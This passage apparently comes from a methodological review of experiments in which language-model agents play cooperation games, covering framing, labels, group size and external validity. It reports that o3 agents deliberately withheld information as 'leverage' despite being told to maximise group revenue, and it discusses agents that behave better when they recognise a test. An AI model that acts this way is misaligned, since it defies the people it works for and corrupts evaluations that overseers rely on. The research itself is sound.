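| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 4 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 64 |
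|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance differences between groups. If half of the users give group-serving instructions, about one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of such users. Those groups do well, and others copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of such users.

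The incentives also changed with group size. The public goods multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from that of the weaker incentive to contribute. Raising the multiplier in proportion to group size would keep the private return constant, but it would also make cooperation far more valuable to the group.

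In the shared-resource game, even groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-serving strategies achieved only about half of the best possible welfare, so selection was not the only problem.

Population size has a different effect from group size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also includes a simulation of users copying successful models, but with groups of six throughout. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At a risk of 0.9, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if users picked models at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, imitation favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, at moderate and high risk. A free-rider that makes its group fail still comes out ahead if that group is the whole population, because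 all its competitors fail too, but in a larger population it has to compete with members of groups that succeeded.

### Do stronger reasoners cooperate less?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that models trained to reason at length before answering are more selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a repeated public goods game in which agents could choose between a group with punishment and one without. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 tended to free-ride, while some non-reasoning models kept contributing heavily. Li and Shirado reached a similar conclusion in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

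Tewolde and colleagues found, by contrast, that in games with no mechanism the newer ordinary models defected as consistently as the reasoning models, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Their best comparison is between Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions defected when there was no mechanism. With mediators, the reasoning version earned 87 per cent of the possible gain and the other 85 per cent. With repetition, they earned 63 and 65 per cent, respectively.

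Differences in instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which leaves little generosity for reasoning to reduce. Such an instruction can have a large effect. In the collective-risk experiment, adding the statement about the player's own payoff, with no other change in wording, cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3.

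Comparing two different models also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, which could have passed on the reasoning models' habits. Most of the ordinary models in their study also reasoned in writing, because the prompt asked them to. Only the Gemini version without reasoning answered directly.

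The games also differ. In a one-shot dilemma, correct reasoning leads an agent trying to maximise its points to defect, while in a game with a good contract it leads the same agent to cooperate. This difference cannot fully explain the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found, because repetition and punishment can make contributing worthwhile. The evidence so far fits the limited claim that reasoning makes some models less generous when they have no stated goal. Running one model with and without reasoning, and with and without a stated goal, would test this claim directly.

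### When helping costs nothing

An agent that defects in any of these dilemmas may simply be following its incentives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* rules out that explanation by using a setting where agents gain nothing by withholding help. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and earns $10,000 per completed task. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, at no charge, and they keep a copy of anything they send. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

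The best plan is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent can then complete its two tasks every two rounds, so ten agents should finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. A simple program that followed this plan averaged 204.

The eight models fell far short of this on average, and general ability did not predict which did well (correlation 0.16). OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the program's total, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. To find out why, the researchers automated requests in one version and sending in another. The agents still had to decide whether to send pieces in the first version, but in the second they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

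| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

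Gemini 2.5 Flash readily sent information but was bad at asking for it. The three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did almost perfectly when sending was automatic, so they understood the task, but they did poorly when they had to send information themselves.

The agents' private notes suggest that o3 withheld information deliberately. In 39.3 per cent of its notes, it wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage, and one o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The rules did not set up a market, and all the agents had the same goal, so bargaining could only slow the group down.

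The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. Without automation, it answered 94.6 per cent of requests. When the system made the requests automatically, its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum, although more complete requests should have helped. The system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages. For this model at least, the test probably measured both willingness to help and the ability to handle many requests.

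The researchers also tried three remedies, including a bonus and an explicit plan. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100, which supports the view that it had already been able to help. Spelling out the best plan raised o3's output by 83 per cent. GPT-5-mini gained more from the plan (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent), even though its main problem had seemed to be unwillingness. It may not have interpreted the instruction to cooperate as meaning that it should answer every request.

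When agents could no longer see other agents' earnings, public messages or their own earlier notes, GPT-4.1-mini's low output more than doubled, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent. Comparing themselves with others may have made some agents competitive, while Claude may have used the same information to coordinate. Because all three were hidden at once, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

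## How can a small game mislead about the agent that plays it?

A model may cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds because of the story, the list of options or the labels in its prompt, rather than because it is cooperative. A researcher can test this by changing one of these features while keeping the payoffs the same.

### The story around the game

In 2004 Liberman, Samuels and Ross reported an experiment in which people played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. Players cooperated much more often when the experimenters called it the Community Game than when they called it the Wall Street Game. The players' reputations for being cooperative did not predict who would cooperate.

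The game's name may have changed what players expected from each other. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* describes a model by Ellingsen and colleagues in which the name affects players' beliefs about how altruistic their opponent is. The inequity-averse player described earlier would cooperate only if they believed that their partner's chance of cooperating was at least 5/6. If a friendlier name raised this belief from 0.7 to 0.9, the player would switch from defecting to cooperating without any change in their preferences.

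In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They combined four games with five stories, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. To compare the influence of games and stories, they measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices when it left one of them out. On this measure, the average game mattered about three times as much as the average story for GPT-4, and about a third as much for GPT-3.5. But neither explained much of GPT-3.5's behaviour, because it mostly defected.

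GPT-4 always cooperated when the story was about friends, whichever game it was playing. It stressed the long-term relationship in its explanations, although there was no reason to consider one under the rules.

An average across models can hide a framing effect. Teo had six sizes of Qwen 2.5 play a public goods game with neutral, cooperative or competitive wording. Neither cooperative nor competitive wording significantly changed first-round contributions overall. But larger models contributed less under competitive wording, as people tend to, while smaller ones contributed more under competitive than cooperative wording. Teo's explanation is that only the larger models understood what the wording implied.

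A researcher should therefore use several stories and report the results for each. To check whether a story works by changing what the agent expects its partner to do, the researcher can tell the agent what its partner has already chosen. If the friends story still raises cooperation, those expectations cannot be the reason.

It is a mistake to treat an agent's behaviour in one story as its response to the payoffs alone. The agent can be right to respond to the story too, since people may owe a friend more than a business rival, and the stories in MoralSim had moral content.

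### The choices on offer

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Dictators often give something away, which looks like generosity. But dictators gave less when List (2007) and Bardsley (2008) also let them take money from the other player.

One explanation is that people follow a norm, and the available options affect what the norm seems to be. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, present a formula for this from earlier work. A player who gives an amount c, below the norm c*, has the utility

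x − γ(c* − c)²,

where x is the money the player keeps and γ is how strongly the player wants to follow the norm. If the player starts with £10, x is 10 − c and the best gift is c* − 1/(2γ). With γ = 0.25 and an equal split as the norm, the player gives 5 − 2 = £3. Now suppose that the option of taking makes it respectable just to leave the other person's money alone, so that c* falls to 0. The same player, with the same γ, takes £2.

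Researchers can check for this by testing the same agent with each set of options. An agent with fixed preferences that gave £3 might take money once that was allowed. But it would not switch to giving nothing, because it had already rejected that option. If an agent does make that switch, the new options must have changed how it ranks the old ones.

Listing cheating as an option may have had a similar effect on DeepSeek-R1 in MoralSim. Most social dilemmas also give the agent no way to leave. An agent that would rather not deal with its partner still has to cooperate or defect, and the researcher then records the choice as kindness or selfishness.

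### Players who misunderstand the game

In a public goods game, a person who contributes may be generous or may not realise that keeping the money pays more. To separate these explanations, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had people play with computers instead of other people. No other person could benefit, yet participants still contributed. Confusion therefore probably explains some of the contributions in ordinary versions of the game.

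Language models can misunderstand a game too. In one of Lorè and Heydari's games, cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, but GPT-3.5 often defected. Lorè and Heydari mention spite as a possible reason, but confusion seems more likely, because the model also made basic arithmetic errors and often failed to identify its best move. GPT-4 always cooperated in this game, but it tended to mistake other games for versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

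The comprehension check described earlier is the usual precaution, but a model that passes it may still not use its knowledge of the game when it plays, as happened in the collective-risk experiment.

A researcher can add two control games. In the first, cooperating is best for everyone, so a model that defects has probably misunderstood the rules. The second repeats the experiment with computer partners. A language model might want to help another program, so the prompt should also say that the partner's points will be thrown away. If the model still cooperates, it cannot be knowingly trying to benefit the partner.

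### Games the model has read about

A model's training data probably includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may repeat the usual answer without working out what the payoffs imply. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* by disguising the game step by step. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds with the classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or with payoffs rescaled to keep the same incentives. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

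| Version | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named, without a hint about the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Presented as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Fully disguised, with actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

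The three larger models kept cooperating when the game's name was removed, but not when the names of the actions were removed. They seem to have responded more to the word "cooperate" than to the game itself. The smallest model probably did recognise the game, because it nearly always defected in the named version but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task. Each disguised version had only a few runs, and the results varied widely, so the exact percentages matter less than the larger models' fall from nearly 100 per cent cooperation.

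Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated which action the smallest model favoured at each layer of the network. With the usual action names, the estimate swung strongly towards cooperation in the late layers before partly reversing. This swing disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square.

Disguising a game does not necessarily reveal what a model really prefers. The same models played 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent and Llama-3 70B in none. Without familiar words, some of the models' play may have been closer to guessing than to a considered strategy.

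Two more versions of the game would help. The first keeps the words but swaps their meanings, so that "cooperate" names the selfish action. A model that still chooses "cooperate" is following the word. The second keeps the story about two prisoners but changes the prison terms so that staying silent is best for each prisoner whatever the other does. A model that still betrays its partner may be repeating the familiar solution. Both tests would be worth running on current models, since the four in this study date from 2024.

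### Labels and order

Some experiments do not use the label swaps described earlier. In the main experiment of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options were always A and B, in that order, and A was the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper acknowledges that the effect of labels and order remains unresolved. By contrast, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asks models which of two situations is morally worse, describes presenting the situations in both orders as standard practice.

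The order of arguments matters, as well as the order of options. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 moral dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. In 13 to 22 per cent of cases, reversing the order of the reasons changed whether the model recommended the action. All four models leaned towards the later reason when the two came in separate messages, but there was no significant overall lean when both came in the same message.

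Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once and a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, but chance would not explain why judgements consistently moved towards the later reason. Repeated games also deliver information one message at a time, so an agent that forgives a partner after a recent kindness may be giving too much weight to whatever it read last.

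Swapping the order does not remove every bias. When a model answers yes or no to a moral question, its answer may reflect its opinion, a preference for one of the words, or the order in which the words appear. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these by asking ten recent models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, with "yes" printed first in some versions and "no" first in others.

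Huang measured the pull towards "yes" on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative number means a pull towards "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the pull was −0.91 with "yes" printed first and −0.49 with "no" printed first. The average, −0.70, is the effect of the word itself. Half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of position, which is negative because the model favoured the option printed last.

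GPT-5.6 Luna, also without extended reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on this test, with a pull of only −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their meaning and order. Luna still tended strongly (0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed, so it leaned towards approving when asked if it approved and towards opposing when asked if it opposed. Swapping words and positions cannot reveal this, because one answer always affirms the question.

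Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored. In a game, this would mean asking "What do you do?" instead of "Will you cooperate?"

A model can also become more consistent without making better judgements. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on its own moral arguments reduced the share of its verdicts that changed when the options were reordered, from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2), and it was about as likely as before to side with whichever party to a dispute told the story.

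### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises it is in an experiment may behave better than it otherwise would. *GT-HarmBench* accepts that models can act differently when they suspect a simulation, and reports a check for this in its own scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasoning of ten models and looked for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The average rate of such behaviour was 0.34 per cent, and no model exceeded 2 per cent.

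If these were the only cases, they could change a model's cooperation rate by at most 2 percentage points. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The scenarios were also realistic stories about subjects such as autonomous weapons, whereas a bare table of points is much easier to recognise as an experiment. The low rate is therefore only weak evidence about the simple games that most researchers use.

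Researchers can also measure behaviour instead of relying on what models write. They tell the agent in half the runs that it is in a test and in the other half that its decision has real consequences. Suppose it cooperates 20 percentage points more often when told about the test. If the agent silently recognises the test in a share s of ordinary runs, and this has the same effect, the cooperation rate across ordinary runs is too high by 20s points. Nobody knows s, but the error cannot exceed 20 points. This assumes that the agent believes what it is told, and the wording of the two statements might also cause a difference.

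### When the environment produces the behaviour

All these problems threaten construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the trait it is said to measure. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own experiment on automated commerce and found that an agent's surroundings can also threaten construct validity.

Zhu and Chang simulated one copy of a Qwen2.5 model selling hotel rooms to another. They tested two safeguards together. One blocked questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped the seller from forcing optional extras, such as breakfast, into the basic package. They measured welfare, meaning the value of the purchase to the buyer minus both the seller's costs and the value of the buyer's best alternative. The price cancels out because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

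Most of the safeguards' apparent benefit disappeared for two of the three models when Zhu and Chang gave all sellers the same form and the same buying procedure. The safeguards had seemed to work well at first, when protected sellers used a form that listed each extra separately and the buyer's program picked the best combination. Unprotected sellers had offered a single package that the buyer could only accept or refuse.

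| Model size (billions of parameters) | Original gain in welfare | Gain with the same form and buying procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 |

The gain that remained in the largest model was also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.5 to 56.6. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers for whom the safeguards had helped this model most, with an average gain of 229 points, and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell to 37.6 points. A fall like this is expected, because picking the largest results from noisy data tends to select those most inflated by chance.

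They then tested whether the "self-interested" sellers were trying to maximise profit. Profit was 33.8 points under a prompt that demanded more of it, compared with 57.5 under the standard prompt. The test covered only three buyers, so it does not show that the sellers ignored their instructions, but there was no good evidence that they followed them either.

Zhu and Chang replaced the sellers with simple programs whose objectives they knew. When the program maximised profit, the safeguards reduced welfare by 24.5 points, because the program was already selling the most efficient package. When the program forced buyers to take extras that cost more to provide than they were worth, the safeguards raised welfare by 18.7 points. Buyers gained 44 points in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at buyers would have missed the difference.

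Zhu and Chang concluded that their original claim was invalid and that the corrected experiment was inconclusive. They did not conclude that safeguards fail, which the evidence could not support either.

A researcher studying reciprocity can test a measure of it on scripted agents. An agent written to reciprocate should score highly, and one written to ignore its partner should not. If the researcher tells a language model to value its partner's points more, the model should cooperate more. If it doesn't, its behaviour is poor evidence of how much it cares about the partner.

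### A worked check

In this example, which uses invented figures, two models play a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. The researcher presents the game in four versions: the named prisoner's dilemma, a neutral task, a story about rival firms and a story about friends. The researcher then repeats all four with a gain of 5 to measure the effect of payoffs as well as wording. Label and option orders are balanced within every version. The table shows the cooperation rates.

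| Wording | Model A, benefit 2 | Model A, benefit 5 | Model B, benefit 2 | Model B, benefit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 86% | 94% | 2% | 58% |
| Neutral task | 36% | 44% | 12% | 68% |
| Rival firms | 16% | 24% | 12% | 68% |
| Friends | 86% | 94% | 22% | 78% |

The overall average is 50 per cent. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the sixteen results from 50, is 1,000. The researcher can divide it as follows:

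- **Payoffs.** The average is 34 per cent with the smaller benefit and 66 with the larger. Each is 16 points from 50, and 16² = 256.
- **Wording.** The four versions average 60, 40, 30 and 70 per cent. Their average squared distance from 50 is 250.
- **Model.** Model A averages 60 per cent and Model B 40, which gives 10² = 100.
- **Interactions.** The remaining 394 arises because the models respond differently, to wording (250) and to payoffs (144).

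With the two models combined, payoffs and wording therefore each explain about a quarter of the variation, but this describes neither model well. Wording explains 98 per cent of the variation within Model A but only 6 per cent within Model B, where payoffs explain the other 94. The large interactions are a sign that the combined figures should not be used alone.

If each run supplies one decision, chance would also add about 16 to the variance of 1,000 with 90 runs of each combination, and about 280 with five runs.

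The percentages also depend on which versions the researcher chose. If the researcher replaced the story about friends with a second neutral task that gave the same results as the first, the share explained by wording would fall from 25 to about 15 per cent, although neither model had changed.

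## What does a result in a small game show about behaviour outside it?

Even an experiment with none of the faults in the previous section shows only how an agent plays one game. External validity is the further question of whether the result holds in other settings. A single example can settle some claims, so they hardly depend on external validity, but a claim about how people or AI systems usually behave needs evidence from outside the game.

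### Possible, necessary and common

The standard example of a minimal model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. He published it in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), and in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) he described a version that readers could play with pennies and dimes on a chessboard. Each coin stands for a resident, and the residents on the eight surrounding squares are its neighbours. A resident with six or more neighbours wants at least three of them to be of its own kind. A resident with three to five neighbours wants at least two, and a resident with one or two neighbours wants at least one. Discontented residents move to a nearby empty square where they would be content.

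Schelling started with the two kinds alternating like the colours of the board, with the four corners empty. A resident in the middle had four neighbours of each kind, and everyone was content. He then removed twenty coins at random and put five back at random. A resident who loses two neighbours of their own kind has only two left among six remaining neighbours, and moves. Others of that kind nearby lose a neighbour like themselves, so some of them move too. The board usually ends up divided into large blocks of one kind, although every resident would have accepted being in a minority.

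Schelling's segregation model shows that strong segregation can arise even when nobody wants to live apart. It doesn't show that mild preferences caused segregation in any actual city, where landlords, lenders and laws have also kept groups apart.

Several results from earlier sections show that cooperation can arise without a particular condition. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift come to reward each other without knowing that anyone else exists, so cooperation does not require awareness of a partner. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation between selfish players, so cooperation does not require an outside authority either.

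A minimal model can also compare mechanisms, because the researcher can change one and hold everything else fixed. In Hintze and Adami's public goods game, artificial neighbours made the other players more cooperative when they imitated those players, but not when they always contributed. This comparison is useful even if nobody has yet observed either kind of neighbour outside the model.

Such a model cannot show how often its conditions hold in real relationships. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit for tat withstands defection if the probability of another round, w, is at least one third. If w is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across real relationships, two thirds of them meet this condition. If it is spread evenly between 0 and one half, only one third do. The model is the same in both cases, so the distribution of w has to be measured in real relationships.

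### Can an invented world be evidence?

Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) argues that Schelling's model of segregation, which uses coins on a board, is an imaginary city that could exist, rather than a real city with the unimportant parts removed. We draw conclusions about real cities from it much as we would draw conclusions about an unstudied city from those we have studied. The inference is stronger when the imaginary city is credible, in the way that a realistic novel is credible because its characters act as such people might.

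Till Grüne-Yanoff made a more limited defence in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009). He uses "minimal" only for models that do not resemble the real world or obey its accepted regularities. On his account, we learn from a model if it affects our confidence in a hypothesis about the world. A credible minimal model presents a possibility worth taking seriously, which is enough to lower our confidence that something is necessary or impossible.

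In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), Roberto Fumagalli objects that people who think we can learn from such models have not explained which features of a model would justify a change of belief. If nothing connects Schelling's checkerboard to real housing, a reader's surprise at the result is not evidence about housing. Surveys could provide a connection by showing that people have mild preferences and move because of them, but then the surveys seem to be what justifies the change of belief, and the model is no longer minimal in the strict sense.

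One reply is that claims of necessity often rest on bad reasoning, which a model can reveal without data. Someone who infers from a city's segregation that its residents must want it has assumed that no other motives could produce the pattern. The board shows that this inference is invalid. But if the claim rests on evidence about how residents behave, Fumagalli is right that the board alone can't refute it.

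Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat had already suggested another reply in *Understanding with Theoretical Models* (2014). Researchers have built a family of models related to Schelling's board, with different neighbourhoods and preferences, and they learn which assumptions matter by comparing them. The family also adds a candidate to the explanations that researchers have to tell apart empirically.

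The need for background knowledge also doesn't make a model useless. You can learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though you need to know how thermometers work to do so. Fumagalli's demand for a link to the world seems reasonable, but a model can still add to the background facts by showing what follows from them.

An experiment with a language model has one advantage over Schelling's board. Schelling decided how his residents would behave, whereas the researcher observes how the model behaves, and companies may deploy that same model elsewhere. If the model exploits a cooperative partner even once, the claim that it never does so is false. The game still doesn't establish how often the model would do so elsewhere, because a model that defects in 40 per cent of rounds will not necessarily let down 40 per cent of its colleagues in an office.

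### Are people who are generous in games generous elsewhere?

Economists have argued about this for two decades. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List divide the value of an action into a moral part and a financial part:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the social norms and s the degree of scrutiny. Norms and scrutiny affect only the moral part, M. Suppose that sharing £10 equally lowers W by 5. When an experimenter is watching, the moral value of sharing might be 6, so the participant shares. If that value falls to 2 when nobody is watching, the participant keeps the money. Levitt and List argued that laboratory experiments tend to exaggerate generosity in this way, and that small stakes, unusual contexts and the kind of person who volunteers can also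 distort the results.

In List's 2006 study, sports-card dealers who took part in experiments gave better cards to buyers who made generous offers. List also sent buyers to dealers who did not know they were being studied. Among these, dealers from out of town, who had less of a local reputation to protect, showed little sign of doing so.

The norms can change even when the payoffs and scrutiny stay the same. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of splitting £10. Participants found offers less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, although the most common response was the same in both cases. An experiment with human givers may therefore be a poor guide to how people will judge the same split when software offers it.

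Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015). He argued that an experiment testing a general theory need not resemble any particular market, and that a field study of one market may not generalise to the next. He found that laboratory and field results usually agreed when researchers had matched the laboratory task closely to the field. He also re-examined the sports-card data and thought the evidence for a difference between laboratory and field was much weaker than List had suggested.

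Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate how much people give from who gives more. People may give much more in a laboratory than outside it, while those who give most there are still among the more generous outside it. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier found this pattern in *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?* (2008). Students at the University of Zurich were more generous in a donation experiment than when the university asked them for real donations, but those who gave more in the experiment also tended to give more when the university asked.

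Other field tests have also linked behaviour in a game to behaviour outside it. Dean Karlan had members of a Peruvian lending programme play a trust game, and reported in 2005 that players who returned more money were more likely to repay their loans up to a year later. Players who sent more money, which is often taken as a measure of trust, had more trouble repaying. Karlan suggested that sending money may measure a taste for gambling. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found in 2011 that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public goods game used nets and traps with larger holes, which let young animals escape.

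Behaviour in a game can be a poor guide to behaviour outside it. In *From the Lab to the Field*, Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest (2012) studied recreational fishermen at a pond where the group earned more if its members caught fewer fish, but the fishermen did not hold back at all. The researchers ruled out the type of participant and the laboratory itself as reasons for the difference from earlier experiments, and concluded that the activity was responsible. People may respond differently to giving up tokens and giving up fishing, even when the payoff structure is the same. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared several standard games with requests for help, donations and past behaviour in the same group of people, and found that the games explained very little of what people did outside them.

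Even a real correlation may be of limited use. Suppose that giving in a game and giving outside it are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. Someone who gives more than the median in the game then has about a 60 per cent chance of giving more than the median outside it. A researcher could still use the game to compare large groups, but an employer using it to choose one honest cashier would do only slightly better than chance.

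### Forty-one models in games and at work

The same question arises for language models, with the advantage that a researcher can test one model in both settings many times. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens did this in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), using 41 open-weight models from twelve families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

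Each model played six games, usually as two groups of five copies, with 50 repetitions. In every game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 10. The last two columns show the choice that represents no cooperation and the choice that is best for everyone if all players make it.

| Game | What the player chooses | No cooperation | Best for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort; the player earns twice the lowest effort of all ten players, minus their own | 0 | 10 |
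| Common pool | Tokens to take from a pool of 100; the remainder is tripled and shared | 10 | 0 |
| Common pool with fines | The same, but players can then pay 1 to fine a member of their group 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Collective risk | Tokens to contribute in each of ten rounds; if the total is below 100, everyone may lose their savings | 0 | 1 |
| O-Ring | Units to withdraw from a shared pool and put into one's own work | 0 | 6 |
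| Public goods | Tokens to put into the group's pool, where they are doubled and shared | 0 | 10 |

The O-Ring game is named after the faulty part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A player who withdraws w units from the 200-unit pool does work of quality w/10 and loses w points. A team's output is 1,000, multiplied by the fraction of the pool that remains and by the work quality of each of its five members. If both teams produce at least 50, every player gets 20 points. When everyone withdraws 6 units, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and each player gains 14 points overall. When everyone withdraws 5, each team produces about 23 and each player loses 5 points. When everyone withdraws 10, each team produces well over 50, but each player gains only 10 points.

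Larger models played slightly closer to the best group outcome, while reasoning models did not differ credibly from the rest. The choice of game mattered far more. In the weakest-link game, 64 per cent of play came close to the best group outcome, compared with 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game.

Kumar and colleagues then tested the same models on a data analysis project. Four teams of two or three agents, all copies of one model, had to analyse a data set, build a predictive model, evaluate it and write a scientific report. The data came from invented problems with known answers in ecology, industrial monitoring, medicine and mapping. All the teams drew on one budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the project could fail if the money ran out. The researchers sampled 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other conditions, and carried out 17,388 runs in total.

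GPT-5.4-mini scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. Quality means sound methods and clear results, so a rigorous-looking report can score well for quality and still be wrong. On a sample of 50 reports, the scores differed from human experts' scores by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A second AI judge's scores agreed well on quality and completeness but less well on accuracy (correlation 0.59).

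The table shows how much each score (from 0 to 1) changed when a model's score in one game was one standard deviation higher and its other game scores, size and scores on three ability benchmarks stayed the same.

| Higher number in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: more effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: taking more | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
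| Common pool with fines: taking more | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: contributing more | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: withdrawing more | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: contributing more | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile robustly predicts how well its teams perform. Their clearest result is for the O-Ring game, where models that withdrew more tended to have teams that wrote worse reports on all three measures.

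### Does cooperation predict better reports?

Most of the table contains little evidence that cooperative models write better reports. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but these were less complete and of lower quality.

Only the O-Ring measure has the same sign in all three columns. If the signs were random and independent, each game would have a one in four chance of matching signs, and the chance of this happening in at least one of six games would be 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82 per cent. The size of the O-Ring coefficients for quality and completeness is therefore better evidence than the matching signs.

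The reported uncertainty is also too small, because the regression treats the 3,473 combinations as independent. Each of the 41 models has only one score per game, however many reports it writes, and all of a model's reports share whatever else is good or bad about it. The regression should allow for this with an error term for each model, as the researchers' analysis of the games did. The equation they give for the reports has no such term, and neither the full results nor the robustness check in the appendices adds one.

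The formula for correlated decisions from the second section gives a rough idea of the damage. Each model appears in about 85 combinations. If the leftover errors of one model's reports have a correlation of 0.3, those 85 carry as much information as 3.2 independent ones, so the whole study has the equivalent of about 130 observations, and the intervals around the game coefficients should be about five times as wide. The 95 per cent intervals would change as follows:

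| Association | Reported interval | Interval if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort and accuracy | 0.008 to 0.030 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| O-Ring withdrawal and accuracy | −0.028 to −0.017 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
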